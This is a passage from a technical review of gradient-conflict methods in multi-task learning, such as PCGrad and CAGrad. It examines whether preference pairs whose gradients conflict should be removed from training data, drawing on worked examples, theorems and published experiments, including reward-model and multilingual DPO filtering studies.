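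Pareto optimality is a weak requirement when people disagree. In the earlier example, seven people prefer answer A and three prefer B. If we treat the majority and the minority as two tasks, any change in the margin helps one group and hurts the other, so every margin is Pareto optimal. The two gradients always point in opposite directions, so $v$ is always zero and the algorithm never leaves its starting point. The plain sum of the losses has a single minimum, at a margin of 0.85, because it counts each vote equally.

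### Gradient surgery step by step

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* introduced a method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It computes one gradient per task and checks the inner product of each pair. If $g_i \cdot g_j$ is zero or positive, it leaves $g_i$ alone. If the inner product is negative, it replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j .$$

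This removes the part of $g_i$ that opposes $g_j$. The remainder is perpendicular to $g_j$, so to first order it has no effect on task $j$. PCGrad does this for every $g_i$, going through the other tasks in random order, and sums the results to get the update.

Suppose two tasks have gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is $-4$, so they conflict, and the first gradient is nearly three times as long as the second. Projection turns $g_1$ into $(2, 2)$ and $g_2$ into $(0, 1)$, which sum to $(2, 3)$. The table compares a small step of size $t$ under five rules.

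| Rule | Weights on $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Combined gradient | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 and 1 | $(3, 1)$ | $-12t$ | $+2t$ |
| PCGrad | 1.25 and 3 | $(2, 3)$ | $-8t$ | $-t$ |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 3/13 and 10/13 | $(2/13, 10/13)$ | $-8t/13$ | $-8t/13$ |
| Delete task 2 | 1 and 0 | $(4, 0)$ | $-16t$ | $+4t$ |
| Delete task 1 | 0 and 1 | $(-1, 1)$ | $+4t$ | $-2t$ |

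Simply summing the two gradients harms the second task, because the first task's gradient dominates. With gradient surgery, the second task improves slightly. Deleting the second task from training harms its performance twice as much as summing does.

The weights in the table show why. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad is equivalent to multiplying each task's gradient by a factor of at least 1 that changes from step to step. With two conflicting tasks, the shorter gradient gets the larger factor. Deletion multiplies one gradient by 0, so a filter that deletes the data behind the shorter gradient shifts the balance in the opposite direction from PCGrad.

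PCGrad's surgery lowers the combined loss by $9t$, compared with $10t$ for the plain sum of the gradients. The combined loss falls by $12t$ when task 2 is absent, but only because $(4, 0)$ is a longer vector than $(3, 1)$. For steps of equal length, the plain sum lowers the combined loss fastest.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, a method that aims to protect the weaker task while still optimizing the combined objective. CAGrad considers every update $d$ within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of the average gradient $g_0$ and picks the one that most helps whichever task gains least. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large $c$ gives the direction of multiple-gradient descent. In the example above, the average gradient changes the losses by $-6t$ and $+t$, while CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ changes them by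 about $-3.8t$ and $-0.1t$. Liu and colleagues prove that for any $c$ below 1, the method converges to a stationary point of the average loss. On the seven-to-three vote it would therefore still reach a margin of 0.85, but more slowly.

### What the PCGrad theorems prove

The PCGrad paper is more cautious about calling gradient conflict harmful than many later works that use it. It states that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since averaging them gives a correct direction for lowering the combined loss. It hypothesizes that they cause trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the combined loss has high curvature along the update.

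Curvature matters because a gradient only predicts the effect of a small step. Suppose both losses in the example have a curvature of 1 in every direction, which adds $5t^2$ to each loss under the plain sum. At $t = 0.1$ the losses change by $-1.15$ and $+0.25$, close to the first-order predictions of $-1.2$ and $+0.2$. At $t = 1$ they change by $-7$ and $+7$, against predictions of $-12$ and $+2$, so the first loss falls by less than predicted and the second rises by more than three times the predicted amount.

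The first theorem assumes two convex, differentiable losses whose sum, $F$, has a gradient that changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If the step size is at most $1/K$, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of $F$ or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed and $F$ may be higher. At such a point, each projection removes the whole gradient, so the parameters stop moving. Kurin and colleagues show that PCGrad stops at any such point even when the losses are not convex.

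The paper's response is that training uses random batches, whose gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed. This is reasonable for tasks with many different examples, but two opposite labels on the same preference pair have exactly opposed gradients at every setting of the parameters. If the majority and the minority in the ten-vote example are two tasks and there is no other data, PCGrad starts at a margin of zero and stays there instead of moving to 0.85. Gradient surgery therefore doesn't guarantee the answer the data support, even though it keeps all the data.

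The second theorem compares a single PCGrad step with a single plain step. It needs two more quantities. One is the similarity of the gradients' lengths, $\Phi = 2\|g_1\|\|g_2\| / (\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2)$, which equals 1 when the lengths match and approaches 0 as they diverge. The other is

$$\xi = (1 - \cos^2\phi)\,\frac{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}{\|g_1 + g_2\|^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. Let $k$ be a lower bound on the curvature of $F$ along the plain step, which cannot exceed $K$. The theorem guarantees that PCGrad leaves $F$ no higher than the plain step does if

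$$\cos\phi \leq -\Phi, \qquad k \geq \xi K, \qquad t \geq \frac{2}{k - \xi K}.$$

The worked example satisfies the first inequality, with a cosine of $-0.71$ and $\Phi = 0.63$. However, $\xi$ is 1.3, so the second would hold only if $k$ were larger than $K$, which is impossible. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for this example at any step size, although the gradients conflict strongly and differ in length. With a curvature of 1 in every direction, surgery always lowers $F$ by less than the plain step does, or raises it by more.

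The third inequality is the most revealing. It requires a step of at least $2/K$, while the first theorem allows at most $1/K$, so no step size satisfies both. It also requires a step of at least $2/k$. The proof of the theorem uses the bound

$$F(\theta - tg) \geq F(\theta) + t\left(\tfrac{1}{2}kt - 1\right)\|g\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the summed gradient. At $t \geq 2/k$ the added term is zero or positive, so the plain step fails to lower the combined loss at all. The theorem thus covers cases in which ordinary training has overshot, and a smaller learning rate might solve the same problem. Neither theorem considers what happens if a developer deletes a task.

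Overshooting occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues ran the Adam optimizer on a two-parameter problem with a steep valley, adapted from one in the PCGrad paper. With the averaged gradient, Adam got stuck jumping between the valley's walls from two of five starting points. PCGrad and multiple-gradient descent reached a Pareto optimal point from all five, but they stopped at the first one they reached, regardless of its average loss.

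*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* also looked for the three conditions in a simulated robot learning to reach for a target and press a button. Curvature stayed high throughout the first 100 iterations. Among steps with conflicting gradients, the theorem's requirements on conflict and gradient length mostly held until the robot began to learn the second task, and held less often after that. In image tasks, by contrast, the training loss fell about as fast with surgery as without it, but surgery improved results on held-out data. The paper suggests that surgery acted as regularization there, reducing overfitting.

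Kurin and colleagues take a similar view of these methods in general, because they found that none consistently beat a well-regularized plain sum of the task losses. Conflicting gradients may even improve generalization. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) calls their role a matter of debate and cites earlier work in which they helped.

### From surgery to deletion

Using these results to argue for removing data means treating deletion as equivalent to projection, single examples as equivalent to tasks, and a permanent choice as equivalent to a correction at one training step. Each of these substitutions is defensible in some circumstances.

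Projection removes only the part of a gradient that conflicts. In the example, $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ keeps its component $(0, 1)$, which does not harm task 1. Deleting the data would remove that component too. PCGrad leaves gradients that agree unchanged, but the filter from Zhang, Tian and colleagues can remove the examples that produce them. It scores each training example by $1 - |\cos|$, where the cosine is between the example's gradient and an "anchor" gradient that represents general knowledge, and its main rule keeps examples with high scores. Because of the absolute value, an example that would strongly improve general knowledge scores as low as one that would strongly damage it.

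*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem that supports dropping a conflicting gradient. The theorem covers a main task with an auxiliary task added only to help it. At each training step, the paper's rule uses the auxiliary gradient if it agrees with the main one and ignores it if it conflicts. With small enough steps, this converges to a local minimum of the main loss, though not necessarily faster than training on the main task alone.

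The proof assumes that the developer doesn't care about the auxiliary task. In the table, their rule gives the "delete task 2" row if task 1 is the main task, and the "delete task 1" row if task 2 is. *GTA* (2025), a paper on text classification with language models, cites PCGrad and uses a rule of this kind. It trains on a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning loss, and when their gradients conflict, it keeps only the reinforcement learning gradient. This is defensible if the supervised loss is just a means of earning more reward. Dropping the gradient from preference data is likewise defensible if the developer generated that data only to support some other objective. When two groups of annotators disagree, the rule is defensible only if someone has already decided that one group's preferences are the main task.

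Treating each example as its own task raises a different problem. PCGrad averages each gradient over a batch of examples from one task, and the model receives a code identifying the task, so it can treat the same input differently in different tasks. A preference pair usually has no code identifying its annotator or criterion. A single example's gradient is also much noisier than an average. If the gradients in one task average 1 along some direction, with a normally distributed spread of standard deviation 3, about 37% of them will point against that average even if every label is right.

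Groups of examples are a reasonable middle ground. *Suppressing Gradient Conflict for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025) applies the idea to different kinds of fake image within a single task, where each group has many members and a known origin. Developers could group preference data in a similar way if they recorded who gave each label and why.

*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (Sankararaman, De and colleagues, 2019) analyzes conflict between individual examples. It measures the worst conflict by a number $\eta$, such that the inner product of any two examples' gradients is never below $-\eta$. Under certain smoothness and growth conditions, stochastic gradient descent that updates on one randomly chosen example at a time, with a constant learning rate, quickly approaches the lowest loss, to within an error bound proportional to $\eta$. Strong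 conflict between examples can therefore slow training or stop it before it reaches the lowest loss.

This theorem is the best theoretical support for the claim that conflicting pairs add noise, but it is only weak support for deleting examples. The theorem concerns the distance to the minimum of the loss on the full dataset. Deleting examples changes that minimum, so a developer needs a separate reason to prefer the new one. Larger batches or a falling learning rate reduce the noise without changing the objective.

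The last replacement applies a decision about one step to the whole of training. Du and colleagues show the risk with a main loss $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, gradient descent on either loss increases $\theta$, so the auxiliary task helps. At $\theta = 5$, the gradients are opposed. A filter that measured conflict at 5 would delete data that would help a model starting from $-20$. In one of their image experiments, the rule began to block an unhelpful auxiliary task only at around step 15,000, so an early measurement would not have revealed the problem. Zhang, Tian and colleagues compute their anchor gradient once and reuse it for the entire selection.

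A single measurement is more trustworthy when the sign of the conflict cannot change. Sankararaman and colleagues note that in logistic regression, each example's gradient is always a multiple of its input. So whether two examples conflict depends only on their inputs and labels. But a lasting conflict isn't necessarily a reason to delete data. The two pairs about answer length also conflict permanently, and the model needs both.

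The practical argument for choosing data in advance is that it takes less compute. Zhang, Tian and colleagues put the overhead of gradient surgery at two to three times the compute of ordinary training, because surgery needs extra gradients at every step. Their method instead computes gradients on a small model and uses the selected data to train a larger one. The lower compute is a good reason to want a filter, but it doesn't make filtering equivalent to surgery.

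Jung, Kang and Han (2026), in *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning*, tested handling gradient conflict through the choice of training data instead of in the optimizer. They studied active learning, which selects the unlabelled images worth paying people to label, and measured conflict between different tasks on the same image. With the same optimizer, a selection score that penalised conflict improved on random choice by 5.9%, compared with 7.6% for a score that ignored conflict. They recommend leaving conflict out of the selection and applying PCGrad during training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflict, because the penalty, like the score used by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, also marked down images on which the tasks strongly agreed. The networks were also small, with about 2.4 million parameters, and were trained from scratch.

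## How often gradients conflict and whether conflict predicts performance

Researchers have tested, mostly on image and translation tasks, whether models perform worse when they train under more gradient conflict and whether methods that suppress conflict beat plain training. They have found little support for either, though we would expect both if gradient conflict were a good reason to remove data.

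### Conflict between tasks and between examples

Gradient surgery treats conflict as occurring between tasks. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) tested whether gradients conflict more between tasks than between examples of a single task. They used three image datasets: Cityscapes (street scenes, with object labelling and depth estimation as the tasks), NYUv2 (indoor scenes, with surface orientation as a third task) and CelebA (faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes). During training, they compared the gradients of two tasks on the same image, and the gradients of one task on two different images.

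The directions of the gradients showed no consistent difference between pairs of tasks and pairs of images. On Cityscapes, the cosines between tasks all fell within the spread of the cosines between images, while on CelebA the cosines between images mostly fell within the spread of those between tasks. In every setting, though, the gradients of two tasks were on average less similar in length than the gradients of two images. This gap stayed about the same throughout training, so a fixed weight on each task could correct it.

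Elich and colleagues call their comparison a coarse indicator because one half holds the image fixed and the other half holds the task fixed. Even so, if gradients from correct examples of one task conflict about as often as gradients from separate tasks, a negative cosine between the gradients of two preference pairs is weak evidence that one label is wrong, or even that the two annotators wanted different things.

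### Whether more conflict means a worse model

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained models on the plain average of the task losses and recorded, in each epoch, the share of task pairs whose gradients conflicted, meaning that their cosine was negative. A very high share usually went with a poor model, as in early training. Below that level, the share had little relation to performance. Conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training while the loss kept falling, which is expected because individual gradients cancel near an optimum.

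The counts were more useful for comparing whole groups of data. The DomainNet dataset shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. The quick drawings stood out from the other styles both in how often their gradients conflicted and in how they performed in joint training. Conflict averaged over a large group may therefore help a developer decide which groups to train together, even if it doesn't track how well a given model is learning.

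Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, varied the amount of conflict between tasks. They split the CIFAR-100 image dataset into 20 small classification tasks, picked three as targets, and trained each target alongside random selections of the others, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks in total. They measured conflict using the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient. Runs with more conflict had noisier gradients and sharper solutions, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss a lot. Earlier work had linked both properties to poor performance on new data, but test accuracy had almost no correlation with conflict in these experiments. On the fish classification task, the selection of tasks with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

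Their measure of conflict also depends on the number of tasks. If $K$ gradients have equal length and are all perpendicular, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with their sum, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. The cosine therefore falls as tasks are added, even when none of them conflict. Larger selections also include more training images, which could raise accuracy, so the experiment doesn't rule out that conflict does some harm and the extra data outweighs it. It does show that a task's low cosine with the rest of the data is a poor predictor of whether adding that task helps.

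Another experiment by Mueller and colleagues is closer to what a data filter has to do. They took half of a dataset of clothing images as the target task and added the other half as a second task, with either correct or randomly shuffled labels. The correct labels raised accuracy on the target, while the shuffled ones lowered it. Yet both runs matched or beat training on the target alone on sharpness, gradient noise and a third measure of training. The difference in accuracy appeared within a few epochs, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. So the harm did not come from conflict preventing the model from reaching a low loss, and the three standard measures did not distinguish useful data from randomly labelled data.

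### Tuned comparisons of surgery and weighted sums

Kurin and colleagues found that no method for suppressing gradient conflict at every step consistently beats the plain sum of the task losses, which is evidence against conflict being what holds multitask models back. They compared PCGrad, multiple-gradient descent and several related methods, with the same tuning and standard regularization for all of them. The benchmarks were two-digit images, CelebA, Cityscapes and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. Earlier papers had reported an advantage for PCGrad on the robot tasks, but it disappeared once Kurin and colleagues stabilized the plain-sum baseline, partly by normalizing the rewards differently. On a version with 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and a run took more than a week instead of about 15 hours.

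Kurin and colleagues also tested whether resolving conflicts explains the effect of a method called GradDrop. GradDrop looks at each parameter separately and, where the tasks' gradients have opposite signs, tends to keep only the positive or only the negative ones, chosen at random. When they replaced this with a random mask that ignored the signs, the results on CelebA were nearly the same, so resolving conflicts was not an important part of GradDrop's effect.

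Their evidence that these methods act as regularizers also comes from CelebA. Without dropout or weight decay, the plain sum began to overfit earlier than the surgery methods. Adding weight decay to the plain sum delayed overfitting in much the same way, and stopping the plain run early was enough to match the other methods' accuracy.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, which was Chinese, German or Romanian. For each combination, they trained 54 models on weighted sums of the two losses, using nine weightings and six learning rates. The best of these models form a curve that gives the lowest loss achievable on one language for each loss on the other. PCGrad, multiple-gradient descent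 and the other methods tested matched this curve or did worse. The task weights implied by the surgery methods hardly changed during most runs, so they behaved much like fixed weights.

They also found that computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. An ordinary model with four times as many layers trained at about the slower speed and did better on both languages.

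Xin and colleagues doubt that gradient surgery regularizes well. Romanian had about 600,000 training examples against 41 million for French, so overfitting was a real risk and a good regularizer should have helped. But a single weighted sum, with weights near 0.3 and 0.7, gave the best test results on both languages, while the surgery methods stayed near equal weights and did much worse. Mueller and colleagues found that surgery sometimes made training stop short, but the tasks where this happened were not reliably the ones that improved. The tie between surgery and plain sums is well supported, but the reason for it is unsettled.

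Poor tuning of the baseline is a likely reason so many earlier papers reported gains. Many researchers try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated this and found that the standard deviation of the results was six to seven times as large when they shifted the grid's starting point as when they reran the best setting with new random seeds. Published error rates on CelebA ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for the plain sum and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, the two methods scored 9.23% and 9.35%, so results for the same method varied across papers by about ten times the difference between the methods. Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data carry the same risk if researchers tune the training only for the filtered set or reuse settings that happen to suit it.

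Even the plain sum's failure on the two-parameter problem from Liu and colleagues depends on the learning rate, which they set to 0.001. When Elich and colleagues repeated the test at 0.01, the plain sum reached the best point from every starting point within about 9,000 steps, while CAGrad took about 11,000.

### The case for surgery

The best argument for surgery is theoretical. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that minimizing a weighted sum of losses can find only the convex part of the set of Pareto optimal solutions. Suppose a model could reach only three pairs of losses on two tasks: $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and the compromise $(0.6, 0.6)$. All three are Pareto optimal. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the compromise always has a weighted loss of 0.6, while the better of the two extremes has at most 0.5. So no choice of weights selects the compromise, although many people would prefer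 it.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that, for linear networks with several tasks, minimizing weighted sums of the task losses cannot in general reach every Pareto optimal point. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for when it can. Gradient surgery methods might therefore find solutions that no weighting can.

This limitation does not arise when the losses are convex. In the ten-vote example, weights of $w$ on the majority's loss and $1-w$ on the minority's give a best margin of $\ln\frac{7w}{3(1-w)}$, which takes every value as $w$ runs from 0 to 1. Neural networks are not convex, so the limitation could matter for them, but Royer and colleagues did not find it to be a problem in practice. On CelebA, their best tuned weights scored 91.28%, CAGrad 91.27% and the plain average 91.23%. When the tasks were six image styles, a small network scored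 46.8% with the plain average and 42.8% with PCGrad, although they note that PCGrad was not designed for that setting. Xin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to supervised learning, and Kurin and colleagues accept that the plain sum may perform worse in some settings.

None of this helps the case for deletion, because any method that looks for a better compromise needs the data from both tasks.

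### Conflict in language models

*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) tested whether language models suffer more from conflict because they share nearly all their parameters between tasks. On two collections of language tasks, GLUE and DecaNLP, it compared T5, a model that reads and writes text for every task, with versions that kept a separate output layer for each task. The average cosine between task gradients followed much the same path in all versions. It was noisy at first, then settled as conflict slowly increased.

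GLUE and DecaNLP had similar levels of gradient conflict, but training on all tasks together had opposite effects on T5's performance. It lowered the average score on GLUE from 77.6 to 75.6 and raised it on DecaNLP from 56.1 to 60.5. Differences in gradient length predicted the results no better.

T5 normally receives a short label naming the task before each input. When Mueller and colleagues removed these labels, the gradients conflicted slightly less by the end of training, but the average of the nine GLUE scores dropped from 75.6 to 69.7 because the model could no longer reliably tell which task to do. Measuring conflict would not have revealed this problem, and adding the labels fixed it without removing any data. This is the most informative result for preference data, since contested preference pairs usually lack such labels too.

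Conflict appears to be rare in pretraining. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. Gradient cosines between languages seldom fell below $-0.1$, and those between kinds of English text were mostly positive. Gradients were more closely aligned for related languages, such as English and German, than for distant ones. PCGrad performed about as well as mixing the data because there were few conflicts to correct.

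These numbers probably understate conflict in preference training. Almost any two texts teach a model some of the same grammar and vocabulary, which helps align their gradients. The DPO gradient subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, which removes much of what fluent texts have in common, so the result depends more on the particular quality the annotator preferred.

Li and colleagues propose adjusting the data mix during training according to the length and noise of each group's gradient, but not its direction. This can also improve results for one group at the expense of another. When they trained on English, Hindi and German, their basic method raised average accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 27.5% to 28.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 11.1 to 9.5 for English but worsened from 9.3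 to 13.9 for German. A version with a fairness term reached 28.9% accuracy and kept German perplexity at 9.5. A language's share of the training could matter even without strong conflict with another language.

### Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied helpfulness and harmlessness, two objectives that often clash in alignment data. They trained 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF preference dataset, the harmlessness part, or both. The mixed models often did worse than the single-objective models. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the mixed model got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

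Results on the individual tests cast doubt on this apparently strong evidence that one kind of data spoils the other. The table shows accuracy on four of these tests, in which a model picks the better of two responses. The first two tests come from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses when it should and answers when it should.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
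| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial (neighbour) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The harmlessness specialist favours refusal for almost every request, and the helpfulness specialist for almost none. They average 52% and 51% over the two XSTest rows, which is about chance. The mixed model scores lower than one of the specialists on each row but averages 75%, because only it has learned which requests to refuse and which to answer. Removing either half of the data to reduce conflict would improve the score on one row but make the model much worse overall.

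The retention scores of 57% and 62% are also measured against a demanding standard, because one model is compared with whichever of two specialists was right on each item. On XSTest the specialists nearly always disagree, so one of them is nearly always right, and no real model could match their combined accuracy.

The last row is less favourable to mixing. LLMBar's adversarial items contain responses that look helpful but don't follow the instructions, and the mixed model does as badly on them as the helpfulness specialist. It may have lost something useful that harmlessness training provides. But the harmlessness specialist also rejects most of the good answers in AlpacaEval, so its success on LLMBar may come from a general tendency to reject helpful-looking text.

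Tanwar and Atanasova also found signs of interference inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Switching off these shared neurons in mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. They then copied the neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. The two specialists' activations tended to move its accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but showed hardly any pattern on helpfulness tests. These measurements of accuracy and neurons in finished models do not show which training pairs had conflicting gradients, or that removing such pairs would have helped.

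### Why a measured conflict can mislead

The sign of a single cosine is unreliable in large models, partly because they have so many parameters. Two unrelated random directions in a space of $p$ dimensions have a cosine that averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{p}$, or about 0.00003 for a billion parameters. Half of all unrelated pairs would count as conflicting, even though their effect on each other's loss would be negligible. Real gradients are not spread evenly over all directions, so their cosines vary more than this, but the size of a cosine still matters much more than its sign. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of $-0.01$, a small gradient step that lowers one loss by 1 unit raises the other by 0.01.

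Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide strong conflict. If we scale $N$ gradients to unit length $u_i$ and write $\bar c$ for their average pairwise cosine, then

$$\Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = N + N(N-1)\,\bar c \;\geq\; 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c \geq -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

The average cosine cannot fall below $-0.026$ for 40 tasks or about $-0.001$ for 1,000 examples. At that limit the scaled gradients cancel completely, even though the average makes them look almost perpendicular.

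Small batches shrink measured cosines towards zero. Suppose the average gradients of two groups have a cosine of $-0.5$, and the random part of each example's gradient is ten times as long as the average. Batches of 1,000 examples from each group would give a typical cosine of $-0.45$, batches of 32 would give $-0.12$, and single examples $-0.005$. Averaging many such cosines, as Mueller and colleagues did over 200 batches, makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this bias. Averaging the gradients before taking the cosine works better. Batch size also affected Royer and colleagues' counts of conflicting pairs. On DomainNet, the variance in the share of conflicting pairs was six times as large when they changed the batch size as when they changed the network's width.

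Storing a full gradient for every example takes a lot of memory, so a filter may store only each gradient's projection onto a few thousand random directions. With $k$ directions, this adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ to a cosine near zero. For $k = 8{,}192$ the error is about 0.011, so a true cosine of $-0.005$ would come out positive roughly a third of the time. Repeating the measurement with new random directions shows how many of the flags depend on the choice of directions.

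Adam can reverse the sign of a raw inner product, as Garima and colleagues warned, because it divides each entry of the gradient by the typical size of that entry in recent steps. Take two examples with gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(-1, 5)$. Their inner product is $-5$, so they conflict, and a plain gradient step on the first raises the loss on the second. If the typical sizes are 10 and 1, Adam turns the first gradient into $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with the second is $+4$, so a step on the first now lowers the loss on the second. A filter that uses raw gradients to choose data for a model trained with Adam would count the first example as harmful when it helps, and most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative.

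The choice of checkpoint also matters, because Li and colleagues found that gradients started out similar and drifted apart. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose two examples have gradients $(s, 1)$ and $(s, -1)$, where $s$ is the part they share and the second entry is particular to each. Their cosine is $(s^2-1)/(s^2+1)$. Early in training, when the model still has much of the shared part to learn, $s$ might be 3 and the cosine 0.8. Once the model has learned most of the shared part and $s$ has dropped to 0.5, the cosine is $-0.6$, although the labels have not changed.

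## Experiments that remove pairs for conflicting with the rest of the data

Three research groups have removed conflicting pairs from training data, working with images, ten languages, and answers rated on several criteria. Each reported a better model. But removing pairs also makes the dataset smaller, and it may remove wrong labels or pairs that the model would learn little from, so a better model alone doesn't show that the conflict was harmful.

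### Images that both win and lose

Gambashidze and colleagues filtered Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of 851,293 pairs in which people compared images made from the same text prompt. It covers 58,960 prompts, with about 14 pairs per prompt. To remove middle-ranked images, which they called contradictory, they kept only the pairs with an outright winner. This left 87,687 pairs for 53,701 prompts, fewer than two per prompt. The filter deleted 90% of the comparisons, including every comparison for 9% of the prompts.

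The paper's main table on filtering compares ordinary DPO, adapted to image models, with the paper's own variant, which measures errors in a space closer to human perception. With the Stable Diffusion XL model, the variant beat ordinary DPO 54.3% of the time on the original data and 65.8% on the filtered data, according to an automatic scorer called PickScore. The caption says that filtering improves both methods, but the figures show only that the gap between them widened. That would also happen if filtering made both methods worse, and made ordinary DPO worse by more. The table therefore doesn't test the filter, which would require training the same method on both datasets and comparing the results directly. Human raters compared the paper's largest runs with earlier models, but those runs used all 851,293 pairs.

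A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. For each prompt, the researchers took an image $x$ that had won more than once and never lost or drawn, an image $y$ that had lost to $x$, and an image $z$ that had lost to $y$. They trained on three combinations of these images for 200 steps with the same settings.

| Training pairs | Median PickScore |
|---|---|
| $x$ over $y$ | 21.94 |
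| $x$ over $y$, and $y$ over $z$ | 21.95 |
| $x$ over $y$, and $x$ over $z$ | 21.99 |

In the middle row, $y$ both wins and loses, so its terms partly cancel. If the cancellation added harmful noise, the score should have fallen, but it didn't. The result is more striking because all three runs had the same number of steps, so the middle run spent about half its training on pairs without the best image.

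Pairing $x$ with a second loser gave the highest score. Gambashidze and colleagues conclude that more losers help and that winners should be as good as possible. Their conclusion may be right, but it doesn't depend on cancellation. The best image appears in every pair in the bottom row and in only half of the pairs in the middle row, so training raises its probability about twice as often. The differences are also very small. PickScore converts the gap between two images' scores into a predicted preference using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, so a gap of 0.05 means people would choose the better image about 51% of the time. Only one result is reported per dataset, so the order of the rows could be due to chance.

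A better argument for keeping outright winners comes from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which points out that DPO has no direct signal to make a good response more likely if that response is missing from the comparisons. It recommends that filters keep high-reward responses well represented, as well as look for clear preferences. The Pick-a-Pic filter keeps the best images, but testing whether it also needs to delete the comparisons among the others would require a training run on the full data and another on 87,687 random pairs.

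### Ten languages and one shared direction

In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that uses the gradients themselves. They were concerned that training a model on preferences in one language would worsen its answers in another.

The model generated its own training data over five rounds. In each round, it wrote four answers to every prompt and graded each from 0 to 5. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers formed a preference pair, unless their grades were equal. The model then trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that penalises length, and the updated model started the next round.

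The filter, ConGrad, works across rounds. During training it keeps a running average of the gradient for each language, updated at every step by

$$G \leftarrow \gamma G + (1-\gamma)\, g,$$

where $g$ is the latest gradient and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that controls how quickly old gradients fade. At the end of the round, it applies PCGrad to the ten averages and adds up the results. The sum is a consensus direction, a term that the version published in 2026 also uses. In the next round, ConGrad computes the gradient of each new pair and its cosine with the consensus direction, then keeps the half of the pairs in each language with the highest cosines. To save memory, it stores the averages in compressed form, using random projections. There is no filtering in the first round because there is no consensus direction yet.

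Selecting within each language prevents the filter from dropping a language that disagrees with the others. But the filter removes half of the pairs however large or small the cosines are, so it can delete pairs that agree with the consensus or keep pairs that oppose it.

The experiment used 1,000 instruction prompts, a different 100 for each of ten languages: English, Italian, Chinese, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish, German, Arabic, Japanese and French. Google Translate produced the versions in the nine other languages. The models were Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

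| Pairs kept | Llama, round 5 | Gemma, round 4 | Gemma, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.52 | 57.51 | 59.53 |
| Random half | 66.32 | 54.25 | 57.25 |
| Largest length gap | 67.03 | 58.94 | 59.52 |
| Smallest length gap | 63.57 | 52.66 | 54.29 |
| Largest reward gap | 70.64 | 67.72 | 61.82 |
| Smallest reward gap | 57.27 | 44.67 | 40.90 |
| Most aligned half (ConGrad) | 72.58 | 68.57 | 64.71 |
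| Least aligned half | 64.06 | 55.58 | 57.01 |

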